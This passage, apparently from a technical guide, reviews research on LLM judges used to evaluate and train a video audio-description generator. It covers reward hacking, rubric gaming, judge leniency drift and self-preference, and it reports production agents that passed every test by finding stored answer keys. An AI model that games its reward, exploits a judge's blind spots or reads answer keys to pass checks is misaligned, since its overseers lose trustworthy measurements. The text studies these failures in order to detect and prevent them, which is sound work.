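Small test sets also inflate scores. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions and solving maths problems. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of items. The final instruction's score on that set was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy on other items when the set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

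These tasks had known correct answers, so the excess came from luck in which items happened to be chosen. A biased judge would add to it. Most of the rewrites were also harmful, and after the first round only 4% to 39% of them really improved on the current instruction.

When Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions on 64 items not used in the selection, the average bias disappeared, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. The team can do the same with new videos to remove the average bias that comes from selecting a prompt for a lucky score. Experts still have to check whether the winning prompt produces better descriptions or just a style the judge overrates.

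### Keeping the best of several drafts

To pick the best of several drafts, the judge has to tell better descriptions of the same video from worse ones, and its overall correlation with experts doesn't measure this. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 questions. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores supplied with the data, but only 0.27 among answers to the same question. Picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest gave 21% of the improvement over random choices that perfect choices would have given.

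The overall figure was higher because some questions get better answers than others from every system. Differences between questions accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores, but they don't help anyone choose between answers to the same question. In the simplest case above, the share of the possible gain equals the correlation. By that rule, the lower figure would give 27%, fairly close to the actual 21%, while the overall figure would give 47%.

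Ties also contributed, because GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and it scored both answers the same in two thirds of pairs. On 7,000 pairs, asking it to compare the two answers directly raised the share of the possible gain achieved from 21% to 61%. About 500 of these pairs contained a deliberately bad answer, which raised both figures, and Landesberg found less consistent gains when choosing from four answers. Irrelevant features can also mislead direct comparison, and *Pairwise or Pointwise?* found that they flip pairwise preferences much more often than scores.

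The team can calculate the lower correlation by subtracting each video's average from both the judge's and the experts' scores. But the team's rated descriptions will make the judge look too good, because they come from a person, an old generator and the current one, whose descriptions differ more than several drafts from one generator do.

### Rewriting on the judge's reasons

When Netflix's judge rejects a recommendation explanation, the system adds the judge's reason to the generator's prompt and generates another draft. After three failed retries, it drops the explanation.

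Kong and colleagues tested this loop on 1,000 explanations from each of four generator models. The share that passed rose with every retry but levelled off after about four. The three stronger generators achieved at least 80% of their possible improvement by the third or fourth retry. The weakest stayed below 50% even after 12 retries. In live tests, Netflix used the strongest generator, and more than 75% of explanations passed within three retries.

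That 75% isn't independent evidence of quality, because the same judge scores the texts and provides the feedback used to rewrite them. A rewrite may fix the problem or merely find wording that the judge accepts. Each retry also adds another chance for a bad text to pass by mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 10% of bad texts, its errors are independent, and every rewrite is still bad. Then 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% of the bad texts will pass within three retries.

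The weakest generator's results are some evidence that luck isn't the main explanation at Netflix. If each of its drafts had even a 10% chance of passing, independent of the others, about 75% of its texts would have passed after 12 retries. Fewer than 50% did, so luck alone evidently doesn't get most bad texts past this judge.

The pass rate of first drafts is a better measure of the generator, since the judge's reasons haven't influenced them. Kong and colleagues suggest that a lasting fall in this rate means the generator has changed, not the judge. But a stricter judge would lower it too, so a team would need its anchor set to identify the cause. Netflix's weekly human ratings include both texts that passed on the first try and texts that passed only after rewriting. Comparing how often people reject each group would show whether rewriting exploits the judge's errors, but the paper doesn't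 report this comparison.

### What Netflix's member test measured

Netflix also tested the explanations on tens of millions of members of its mobile app for five weeks. Some members saw explanations that had passed the judge, and the others saw none. The explanations led to a 0.2% increase in viewing of titles that members hadn't watched before and a 0.3% increase in sessions in which a member found something to play. Both increases are relative and statistically significant at the 5% level. No member escalated a complaint about the quality of an explanation.

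This is good evidence that showing these explanations changes what people watch, because it comes from a controlled experiment that didn't depend on the judge. It is weak evidence about their quality, because an explanation can persuade someone to try a film by misdescribing it. The test also had no group that saw unfiltered or unrevised explanations, so it can't show whether the judge or the rewriting contributed anything. Kong and colleagues reported only the measures they considered most relevant to discovering new titles.

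For audio description, the team should have blind viewers compare descriptions that went through the judge's loop with the generator's first drafts. Comparing judge-approved narration with silence would be the equivalent mistake, because blind viewers would probably prefer almost any competent narration.

### Training the generator on the judge's scores

In reinforcement learning, the generator writes several texts for each prompt, the judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. After hundreds of rounds, the generator can produce texts it would almost never have written before, including kinds that nobody has tested the judge on. Reward hacking is earning higher scores by exploiting the judge's errors or gaps in its rubric. Reward overoptimisation is the point at which further training raises the score but lowers quality.

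Gao and colleagues measured this effect in 2022 with reward models, which are trained to predict which of two texts people prefer. A large reward model stood in for human raters, and the researchers trained smaller ones on its preferences. As they optimised a generator against a smaller model, the large model's scores rose and then fell. For best-of-n selection, the rise and fall followed this curve:

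quality gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the selected texts have moved from the generator's original output, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β is how quickly errors reduce that rate. The gain peaks at d = α / 2β. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall in quality after the peak, since quality would then always rise with the score.

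The number of human ratings limits how much optimisation is worthwhile. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as:

√(the smaller of log M and K)

M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and K is how far the generator may move from its starting point. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation brings no real gain. Increasing M from 1,000 to a million raises the maximum real gain by a factor of only about 1.4.

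### Which weakness a generator finds first

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, divide a judge's score into quality, bias and random noise. Over many training rounds the noise tends to average out, but the bias rewards the same feature every time. To observe this, they added a bonus to a judge's score whenever a text contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise or certain words. In six of eight settings, the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it levelled off or fell. The gap began to open between steps 68 and 478, generally sooner if the feature already tended to appear in good answers.

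A judge's accuracy doesn't predict which weakness a generator will exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained small models on maths problems with judges that sometimes accepted worthless answers, such as a lone bracket. They predicted the first exploited flaw from its exposure:

exposure = how often the generator produces the flaw × how often the judge accepts it

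In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the generator first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure. The flaw that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs. In ordinary tests, one judge was 97.9% accurate and another 93.3%, but generators exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one of three. The researchers had taught the generators these flaws because they were otherwise too rare.

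The team can estimate exposure before training. Suppose 5% of its drafts describe someone as worried without any visible sign of it, and the judge accepts 40% of these descriptions. The exposure is 2%. If 0.2% of drafts contain an invented caption and the judge accepts 95% of those, the exposure is only 0.19%. The team should fix the invented emotions first, even though the judge rejects a larger share of them.

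### When the rubric is the reward

Two studies from 2026 measured reward hacking with written rubrics by scoring the same texts with both the training judge and a stronger judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, each with its own list of criteria. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same criteria but had no influence on training, so any gap between the panel's score and the training judge's score came from the judges.

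Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the training judge had started to credit since the last check and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | New credits the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 83% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 76% | 63%, rising to 75% |
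| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92% | 15% to 21% throughout |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92% | 19% to 28% throughout |

Despite 83% agreement, almost two fifths of what the weak medical judge newly rewarded was already wrong at the first check. Its scores kept rising long after the panel's had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by physicians, the model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. The model trained with the stronger judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

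The judges wrongly credited criteria in three ways, each about equally common. They accepted answers that met only some parts of a criterion, answers that only implied the required claim, and answers that gave a related idea instead of the specific one. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. All three mistakes are possible with a coverage check such as "says that the woman opens the smoking oven", so the team should split it into separate checks for the woman, the action and the smoke, plus one that links them.

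### A rubric can fail even if the judge follows it

Using a stronger judge didn't solve every problem in the medical run. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78% when it didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, the panel rated the trained model 1.1 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.9 lower for factual correctness, 2.9 lower for conciseness and 1.0 lower overall.

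Mahmoud and colleagues found that answers almost tripled in length during training and contained more false claims. They trace this to the rubrics, which gave about 90% of the weight to criteria that an answer could meet by including something, and under 9% to criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content. The evidence is correlational, since they didn't test whether training on a more balanced rubric would fix the problem.

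A generator trained only on the team's coverage scores would have the same incentive to mention everything, and its narration would run over the dialogue. Training only on accuracy would encourage it to say little, because omissions don't lower the accuracy score. "Someone is in a kitchen" earns a 5 for the oven clip. The team needs to reward all four dimensions together and keep the rule that a major error limits the score.

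### Rubric dropout

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same divergence and tested a remedy. They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a judge that cost 20 times as much, both scored the model's answers to separate test questions. In the medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model, both judges' scores rose until about step 240. Claude's then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%.

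Rubric dropout removes a random part of each rubric at every training step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a neat list, earns a reward only some of the time. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their scores comparable. Tests always use the full rubric. The table compares the same model without dropout and with about half the criteria removed.

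| Test | Criteria removed | Stronger judge's best score | Stronger judge's average, steps 400–600 | Gap between the judges, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.3 points |
| Medicine | About half | 31.5% | 30.1% | 38.4 points |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.2 points |
| Science | About half | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5 points |

Dropout reduced the decline after the peak but hardly changed the best score. A team that could recognise the peak and stop there would do better than one that kept training with dropout. Removing 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best, while removing 60% gave a slightly worse result than removing none. In science, the gains were largest on criteria that required comparisons, limitations or other substantial content. Without dropout, answers from late in training were largely headings and placeholder lists, and every science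 answer hit the length limit.

Similar criteria weaken the effect. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear together only 0.5³ = 12.5% of the time. Block dropout therefore groups criteria with similar wording and removes each group as a whole. In tests, it raised the stronger judge's average by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

The 7-point gain in science is more convincing than the smaller gains, which may be due to chance because Yang and colleagues ran almost every setting only once. They repeated only the medical test with the 4-billion-parameter model, where ordinary dropout averaged 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in the other. The model without dropout averaged 23.2%. Block dropout's largest reported advantage comes from comparing it with the weaker ordinary-dropout run.

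Dropout suits rubrics with many criteria, and the medical rubrics here had about 30. The team's four dimensions are too few, because dropping two could leave a step that rewards coverage and ignores accuracy. The team could instead randomly leave out some coverage checks for each clip and always keep the accuracy rule.

### The stronger judge can be wrong too

Both studies infer a loss of quality from the scores of other AI models, which also make mistakes. Yang and colleagues reply that a constant bias can't produce the pattern they found. A judge that is always 10 points too harsh lowers its whole curve, but doesn't make it fall while the other judge's curve rises. They accept that a bias could produce this pattern if it changed with the texts. For example, if Claude disliked long lists more than experts do, its scores would fall as lists became more common.

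Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with medical and science experts on about 3,200 pass/fail labels per subject. They used macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on passes and fails and is 100 for a perfect judge. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, so the panel was no closer to the experts than the stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 80. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The answers in this check came from older GPT-4 models that nobody had trained against these judges, so the check doesn't show how well the panel judges texts after optimisation.

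If the training judge and the panel make the same mistakes, a generator can exploit them without opening a gap between the two sets of scores, so the comparison would miss that reward hacking. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have made the same mistake. Mahmoud and colleagues also count a credit as wrong only if all three panel members reject it, so they probably miss some wrong credits.

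Answers became nearly three times as long or ran into the length limit, and this part of the evidence doesn't depend on a judge. It makes the decline very likely in these experiments, but the size of the decline is uncertain because neither study had people rate the trained models' answers.

During training, the team can regularly score the generator with an independent judge, which comes from another model family and is used only for measurement, and use those scores to decide when to stop. The independent judge will probably overrate the chosen checkpoint, because it was chosen for its high score, so experts have to make the final comparison. They should rate descriptions by the old and new generators for the same 40 new videos, without knowing which generator wrote which. Suppose coverage improves by 0.6 points in the training judge's ratings but 0.2 in the experts', and the differences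 between the experts' ratings of the two descriptions of each video have a standard deviation of 0.9. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 0.9 / √40 = 0.28 points, so the experts' result rules out a gain as large as 0.6 but is also consistent with no improvement.

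## Improving the judge and the generator together

A fixed judge becomes less useful as the generator improves. The generator may learn to exploit the judge's errors, or its descriptions may all become good enough to earn nearly the same score. Researchers have therefore tried updating the judge on the generator's latest descriptions, so that both improve together.

Equal scores can stop training altogether. In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the program compares each draft's score with the average for all drafts of the same prompt:

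advantage = (draft's score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Training makes drafts with a positive advantage more likely. If eight drafts for the oven clip score 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5 and 5, the advantages are −1 for the 4s and +1 for the 5s. If all eight score 5, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from the clip, even if some drafts are clearly better than others.

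*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often all responses to a prompt tie with the same score. In a run that retrained the rubric writer on a fixed schedule, this happened on 27% of prompts at step 600 and 44% at step 1,000. In a run with the paper's own method, RACE, about 95% of the ties were at scores of at least 0.8 out of 1, so nearly all of them came from rubrics that had become too easy.

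*EvoLM* (2026) argues more broadly that people can't supervise abilities beyond their own and that fixed criteria can't adapt to a changing generator. The point about fixed criteria applies to audio description, but the point about people matters little there, since a describer can still see who opened the oven.

### Four designs

RACE retrains the model that writes the rubrics. In *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a separate model repairs the scoring system during training. *JET* (Teng, Cai and An, 2026) improves a judge first and freezes it before the system it judges starts to change. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a single model writes responses, judges them and judges its own judgments.

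| Method | What changes besides the generator | What guides that change | What stays fixed | What measures the final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | The rubric writer | Pairs of responses that the old rubric barely separated | A small judge model | Eight benchmarks with known answers or tests |
| EvoRS | The criteria, the type of scoring and how scores combine | Regular audits of recent outputs | The scoring model | Three outside AI judges |
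| JET | The judge's program | Tasks with known rewards | The judge, once the agent starts changing | True rewards |
| Meta-Rewarding | The judge, which is also the generator | The model's comparisons of its own judgments | The rubric | GPT-4 |

### RACE

RACE uses one model, Qwen3-8B, to write both the responses and a rubric for each prompt. A smaller frozen model, Qwen3-1.7B, applies the rubrics. Training alternates between the two kinds of writing:

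1. The model writes a rubric and eight responses for each prompt, and the judge scores the responses.
2. If the scores differ enough, the model trains on them.
3. If the scores are nearly equal, the program checks whether the responses are also alike. It skips the prompt if they are. Otherwise it blames the rubric and stores the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses.
4. Once high, nearly equal scores become common, training switches to the rubrics. The model writes eight new rubrics for each stored pair and earns a reward for separating the pair more clearly.
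5. When the rubrics stop improving, training returns to the responses.

The reward for a new rubric is:

rubric reward = new score gap / old score gap, limited to between −1 and 1

The method assumes that the old rubric's order was right, because the new gap is negative if the new rubric reverses that order. Suppose the old rubric gave the swapped oven description 0.80 and the correct one 0.75, a gap of 0.05. A better rubric might give them 0.40 and 0.90. Its gap would be −0.50, so it would get the lowest possible reward even though it corrected the mistake.

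The table shows average results after 500 updates to the response writer. For comparison, it includes RRD, the best of the methods that write rubrics before training.

| Method | How the rubrics change | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| RRD | They don't change during training | 71.1 |
| RLCER | One model learns to write responses and rubrics at the same time | 68.6 |
| Rubric-ARM | The rubric writer and the judge take turns learning from preference labels | 70.8 |
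| EvoLM | Training switches between responses and rubrics every 50 steps | 71.3 |
| RACE | Training switches when the scores stop separating responses | 73.0 |

Only RACE clearly beat fixed rubrics, and its advantage depended on its settings. Its average fell to 71.4 with shorter phases or a lower target for the share of prompts it skips. Still, the benchmarks have known answers, so the gain can't come from a lenient judge. The share of tied groups also stayed at about 24% under RACE instead of growing.

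Its rubrics became more specific during training. For a question about the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48, EvoLM's rubric required "the correct maximum-area value", while RACE's specified 144 square units. A specific rubric is easier for a small judge to apply. But if the model writes a wrong answer into its rubric, the rubric will reward the same wrong answer in the model's responses.

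Chen and colleagues also report that a judge that scores well on a test can still train a poor generator. A conventional reward model scored 86.4 on RewardBench2, a test of judges, while RACE's rubrics scored 49.2. Yet the generator trained on that reward model was the worst in the comparison, at 63.5.

### EvoRS

Every five training steps, EvoRS has GPT-5.4 read recent outputs and their scores, look for a fault in the scoring and draft several repairs. A program then runs the current scoring system and each repair on the same outputs. It adopts a repair only if it fixes the fault, leaves the scores of good texts unchanged and still gives different scores to responses to the same prompt. These checks would have stopped the placeholder rubric that Wahi's program accepted, because every item got the same score under that rubric.

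A repair to the judge can change the type of scoring as well as the criteria. Li and colleagues scored 20 texts that cited invented authorities. The texts averaged 0.71 on a continuous scale and 0.96 on a checklist, but 0.42 when the judge deducted points for flaws. Rewording the checklist might not have helped much.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on writing and role-play. Three AI judges from different companies scored the results without knowing which method produced them.

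| Training | Writing | Role-play | Repeated phrases in role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9 | 60.9 | 22.9% |
| Fixed rubric for each prompt | 56.5 | 60.0 | 31.1% |
| Criteria added from current outputs (RLER) | 56.2 | 59.6 | 40.1% |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 | 12.2% |
| EvoRS's final scoring system, used from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 | not reported |

The role-play result is strong. EvoRS beat the fixed rubrics in 145 of 194 matched conversations, and all three judges ranked it first. The repetition figures don't depend on a judge because they come from counting phrases. In the last row, training with the finished scoring system from the beginning did much worse, which suggests that gradual repair matters. On writing, the result was close to even, with EvoRS winning 502 comparisons against the fixed rubrics and losing 463.

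A separate audit found tricks such as invented statistics in 7.7% of the untrained model's writing, 14.7% after training with fixed rubrics and 6.5% after training with EvoRS. The audit's categories came from the untrained model's outputs, and GPT-5.4 was not given them. People checked some of the role-play audit, but AI models scored the overall quality.

### JET

Teng and colleagues changed the judge first, then froze it while they changed the agent. Their judge is a program that extracts evidence from the record of an online shopping task, has a language model assess it and adjusts the score. A code-writing model rewrote this program over 20 rounds to predict known rewards for clothing purchases. The researchers then used the frozen judge to guide 40 rounds of changes to a shopping agent that bought other products. They kept the true rewards hidden until the end.

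These are the results on unseen tasks for agents that started from a basic program, averaged over five runs.

| Guidance | Average reward | Tasks fully solved |
|---|---|---|
| The code-writing model scores its own agents | 0.63 | 24.8% |
| Judge with a fixed rubric | 0.70 | 37.2% |
| Improved judge, then frozen | 0.79 | 50.6% |

For agents already tuned on clothing, the improved judge's advantage over the fixed rubric was only 0.025, which could be chance.

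A score mapping would not have achieved the same improvement. An isotonic mapping reduced the fixed-rubric judge's average error on clothing from 0.158 to 0.149, while the rewritten judge's error was 0.117. Most of the gain in reward during the search came from better guidance along the way, and only about a tenth came from picking the best finished agent more accurately.

The improved judge's error rose to between 0.17 and 0.18 on the new products, so even a successful judge needs retesting when the material changes. JET's problem was also easier than audio description, because the rule for calculating the true reward was the same for every product. The invented team can still follow the same order as JET, updating the judge on expert ratings, freezing it and then improving the generator.

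### Meta-Rewarding

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* gives an early example of a single model improving as both generator and judge. In each round, Llama-3-8B wrote seven responses to each prompt and scored every response 11 times. It then compared its judgments in pairs and chose the more accurate one. In the first two rounds, the researchers trained it to prefer its better responses and its better judgments. In the last two, they trained it only to prefer its better responses, because its comparisons of judgments had become too biased.

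After four rounds, the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo had risen from 22.9% to 39.4%. The same process without judge training reached 35.5%. GPT-4 scored these comparisons, so the measured improvement didn't depend on the model's scores for its own outputs. The model's agreement with human rankings also rose, but the gain didn't last into the later rounds.

### Scores that rise while the text stays the same

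The *Meta-Rewarding* judge became more generous. After two rounds of training, its average score for responses by the original Llama model rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, although that model hadn't changed. When it compared two of its own judgments that gave different scores, it chose the one with the higher score 98% of the time, up from 63%.

Anyone who tracked progress with the latest version of this judge could have seen a gain of 0.6 points even if the generator had not improved. The invented team's anchor set would reveal the change in the judge, provided the team never trains the judge on the anchors. If it does, the judge can memorise the right scores for the anchors while becoming more lenient on everything else.

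### Shared blind spots

A judge from the same model family as the generator may miss errors that both models make, such as identifying a cello as a double bass. Further rounds of joint training would reinforce these errors.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this tendency with criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or code passes a test. They compared how often a judge wrongly passes its own failures with how often it wrongly passes those of unrelated models:

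self-preference ratio = share of own failures passed / share of unrelated models' failures passed

A judge that passes 6% of its own failures and 4% of other models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. On instruction-following tasks, 11 of 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically clear for only two. On coding tasks, GPT-5 had a ratio of 20, even though it gave the right verdict on 97% of the tests. A likely explanation is that a model that misunderstands a task when writing the code also misunderstands it when judging.

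Not every model favors its own outputs. On medical conversations, GPT-5 did, with a ratio of 1.54, but Llama 4 Maverick was harsher on itself than on other models, with a ratio of 0.71. The reference was a majority vote of five AI judges, because no program can check medical answers. The bias changed some models' overall scores by up to 10 points. On the instruction-following tasks, a vote among five model families reduced self-preference but didn't remove it.

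Hiding the generator's name does little to reduce a judge's bias toward its own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares each judge's ranking of its own medical answers with outside judges' rankings of the same answers. In the single-question test, every judge ranked its own answers higher than the outside judges did, and concealing which model wrote them removed only about 8% of the bias. The preference therefore seems to come mostly from the text itself.

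A judge from another company is a better choice, but it may not be fully independent. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, even outside their own family. A judge's leniency can also vary between generator families. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), an AI judge gave texts produced with GPT models an average of 3.85 and texts produced with Claude models 3.56, a gap of 0.29. Human raters gave them 3.52 and 3.40, a gap of 0.12. If the team switches to a generator from another family, it has to measure the judge's error again.

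### A rubric that follows the generator

Updates that favor rubrics for giving the current drafts different scores can remove criteria that matter. Suppose the generator never reads out text messages that appear on screen. All eight drafts for a vlog fail the coverage check for these messages, so the check doesn't help tell the drafts apart, and an automatic update can drop it. Coverage scores then rise, but blind viewers still miss the messages.

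RLER, one of the methods in the EvoRS comparison, adds criteria based on current outputs and drops those that no longer distinguish between responses. In role-play, it improved character fidelity by 2.9 points and story consistency by 1.8, but the characters' human-likeness fell by 4.4 points and story quality by 5.4. Fixed rubrics led to a similar pattern, so dropping criteria may not be the cause. Still, adding new criteria doesn't guarantee balanced improvement.

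The team can protect its standard by keeping a list of required checks that only its describers may change. The rest of the rubric can adapt to the generator's latest mistakes.

### Experts who see the judge's scores

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested an arrangement similar to showing experts the judge's score and asking them to correct it. In the study, 410 crowd workers labelled the themes of quotes from community conversations. Some saw labels suggested by an AI model, and others worked alone.

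The AI's suggested labels didn't save time. On the main dataset, workers took 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. Workers with suggestions felt more confident, but they adopted many of the AI's labels and significantly changed the overall mix of labels. When Schroeder and colleagues tested the AI model against these labels, its measured performance rose significantly.

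Trained describers with a detailed rubric may resist suggestions better than crowd workers labelling subjective themes, but even a modest effect would distort a calibration test. Suppose an expert would rate a description 3.4 on their own and the judge rates it 4.4. If seeing the judge's score moves the expert's rating 30% of the way towards it, the rating becomes 3.7 and the measured error falls from 1.0 to 0.7, even though the judge hasn't changed.

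Earlier scores also bias AI judges. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* tried step-by-step reasoning and an explicit warning in only one numerical test, and neither reduced the effect of an earlier score. The safest approach is to hide earlier scores from both experts and AI judges.

### Test items that leak into tuning

In one of Wahi's production systems, agents passed 100% of their tests because they had found stored answer keys. Their true pass rate was 68%. A less obvious leak occurs when the team adds an expert's comment on a test description to the rubric. The judge will then score that description more accurately, whether or not its scoring of other descriptions has improved.

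In Wahi's later system, the models that diagnose failures and draft changes see only training cases and have no access to files. A separate component runs the tests. The system raises a warning when results improve on training cases but not on held-out cases.

It also includes canary cases, which a system can pass only if it has access to the stored answers. For example, the team could store a false expert score of 1 for a flawless description. A judge that gives the description a 1 probably had access to the stored score.

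### A design that keeps measurement separate

The team can improve its judge and generator together if it measures the results with people and models that don't guide the improvement. It needs a training judge, which it updates and uses to improve the generator, and an independent judge, which stays fixed and never influences a prompt, a rubric or the choice of a training example. Each cycle has six steps:

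1. The team updates the training judge on expert ratings from earlier cycles, tests it and freezes it.
2. It improves the generator against this judge and freezes the generator too.
3. It picks 40 videos that played no part in either update. The new generator and the original one, kept from before the first cycle, both describe them.
4. Three describers rate all 80 descriptions in random order. They don't know which generator wrote each description or how the judges scored it. Ten old anchors go into the same batch.
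5. Both judges score the same 80 descriptions.
6. Blind viewers listen to the videos and answer questions about them.

At five minutes per rating, step 4 takes 22.5 hours of expert time. Having experts rate the original generator's descriptions every time makes the comparison much more reliable. If the experts become stricter or the videos get harder, both generators' scores should fall, but the gap between them should stay about the same. The re-rated anchors help distinguish stricter experts from harder videos.

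The viewers' test measures whether people can follow the video, which none of the scores measures directly. A sighted describer writes questions such as "Who opened the oven?" before reading either description. Each of 20 viewers hears half the videos with the old narration and the other half with the new. If the difference between a viewer's percentages of correct answers for the two narrations has a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% margin of error for the average difference is 1.96 × 10 / √20 = 4.4 points.

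After recording the results, the team can use the expert ratings to update the training judge for the next cycle. The team then needs 40 new videos for the next test.

### Three cycles of coverage scores

Suppose the team follows this design for three cycles and gets these coverage results. Each cell gives the new generator's result, the original generator's result, and the gain, in that order.

| Cycle | Training judge | Independent judge | Experts | Viewers' correct answers |
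|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 / 3.6 (+0.4) | 3.9 / 3.6 (+0.3) | 3.9 / 3.5 (+0.4) | 70% / 64% (+6) |
| 2 | 4.4 / 3.7 (+0.7) | 4.1 / 3.6 (+0.5) | 4.0 / 3.5 (+0.5) | 71% / 64% (+7) |
| 3 | 4.8 / 3.9 (+0.9) | 4.2 / 3.6 (+0.6) | 3.9 / 3.4 (+0.5) | 70% / 64% (+6) |

With 40 videos, each gain in the experts' scores has a margin of ± 0.28, as in the comparison of old and new generators against a fixed judge.

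The improvement in cycle 1 is real, since the experts' interval (0.12 to 0.68) and the viewers' interval (1.6 to 10.4 points) both exclude zero. The team should use the new generator if its accuracy, clarity and timing haven't become worse.

The cycle 2 generator is still better than the original, but the team can't tell whether it is better than the cycle 1 generator. The gain measured by experts grew by only 0.1, and the margin for that change is √(0.28² + 0.28²) = 0.40. This is consistent with both no further progress and the extra 0.3 in the training judge's scores. To find out, the team should have experts compare the cycle 1 and cycle 2 generators on the same new videos. Until then, it has no good reason to replace the cycle 1 generator.

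By cycle 3, the training judge overstates the improvement. It measures a gain of 0.9, above the top of the experts' interval, 0.78. Its average for the new generator has risen by 0.8 since cycle 1, but its average for the original generator has also risen by 0.3. The original generator hasn't changed, and neither the experts nor the independent judge scored it higher, so the training judge has probably become more lenient. The remaining 0.5 of the new generator's rise comes from a widening gap between the two generators, and the experts confirm only 0.1 of that.

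The experts' average score for the new generator fell from 4.0 to 3.9, but the original generator's average fell by the same amount, so the drop isn't evidence that the descriptions became worse. The experts also had room to give higher scores, since 3.9 is well below the maximum of 5.

The team should stop training against this version of the judge and keep the cycle 1 generator unless a later one has beaten it in a direct comparison. It should then read the descriptions where the judge's scores were furthest above the experts'. For example, if many of them list background objects but leave out the main action, the coverage rubric needs a rule about which details matter most. The team can add that rule and test the revised judge before changing the generator again.
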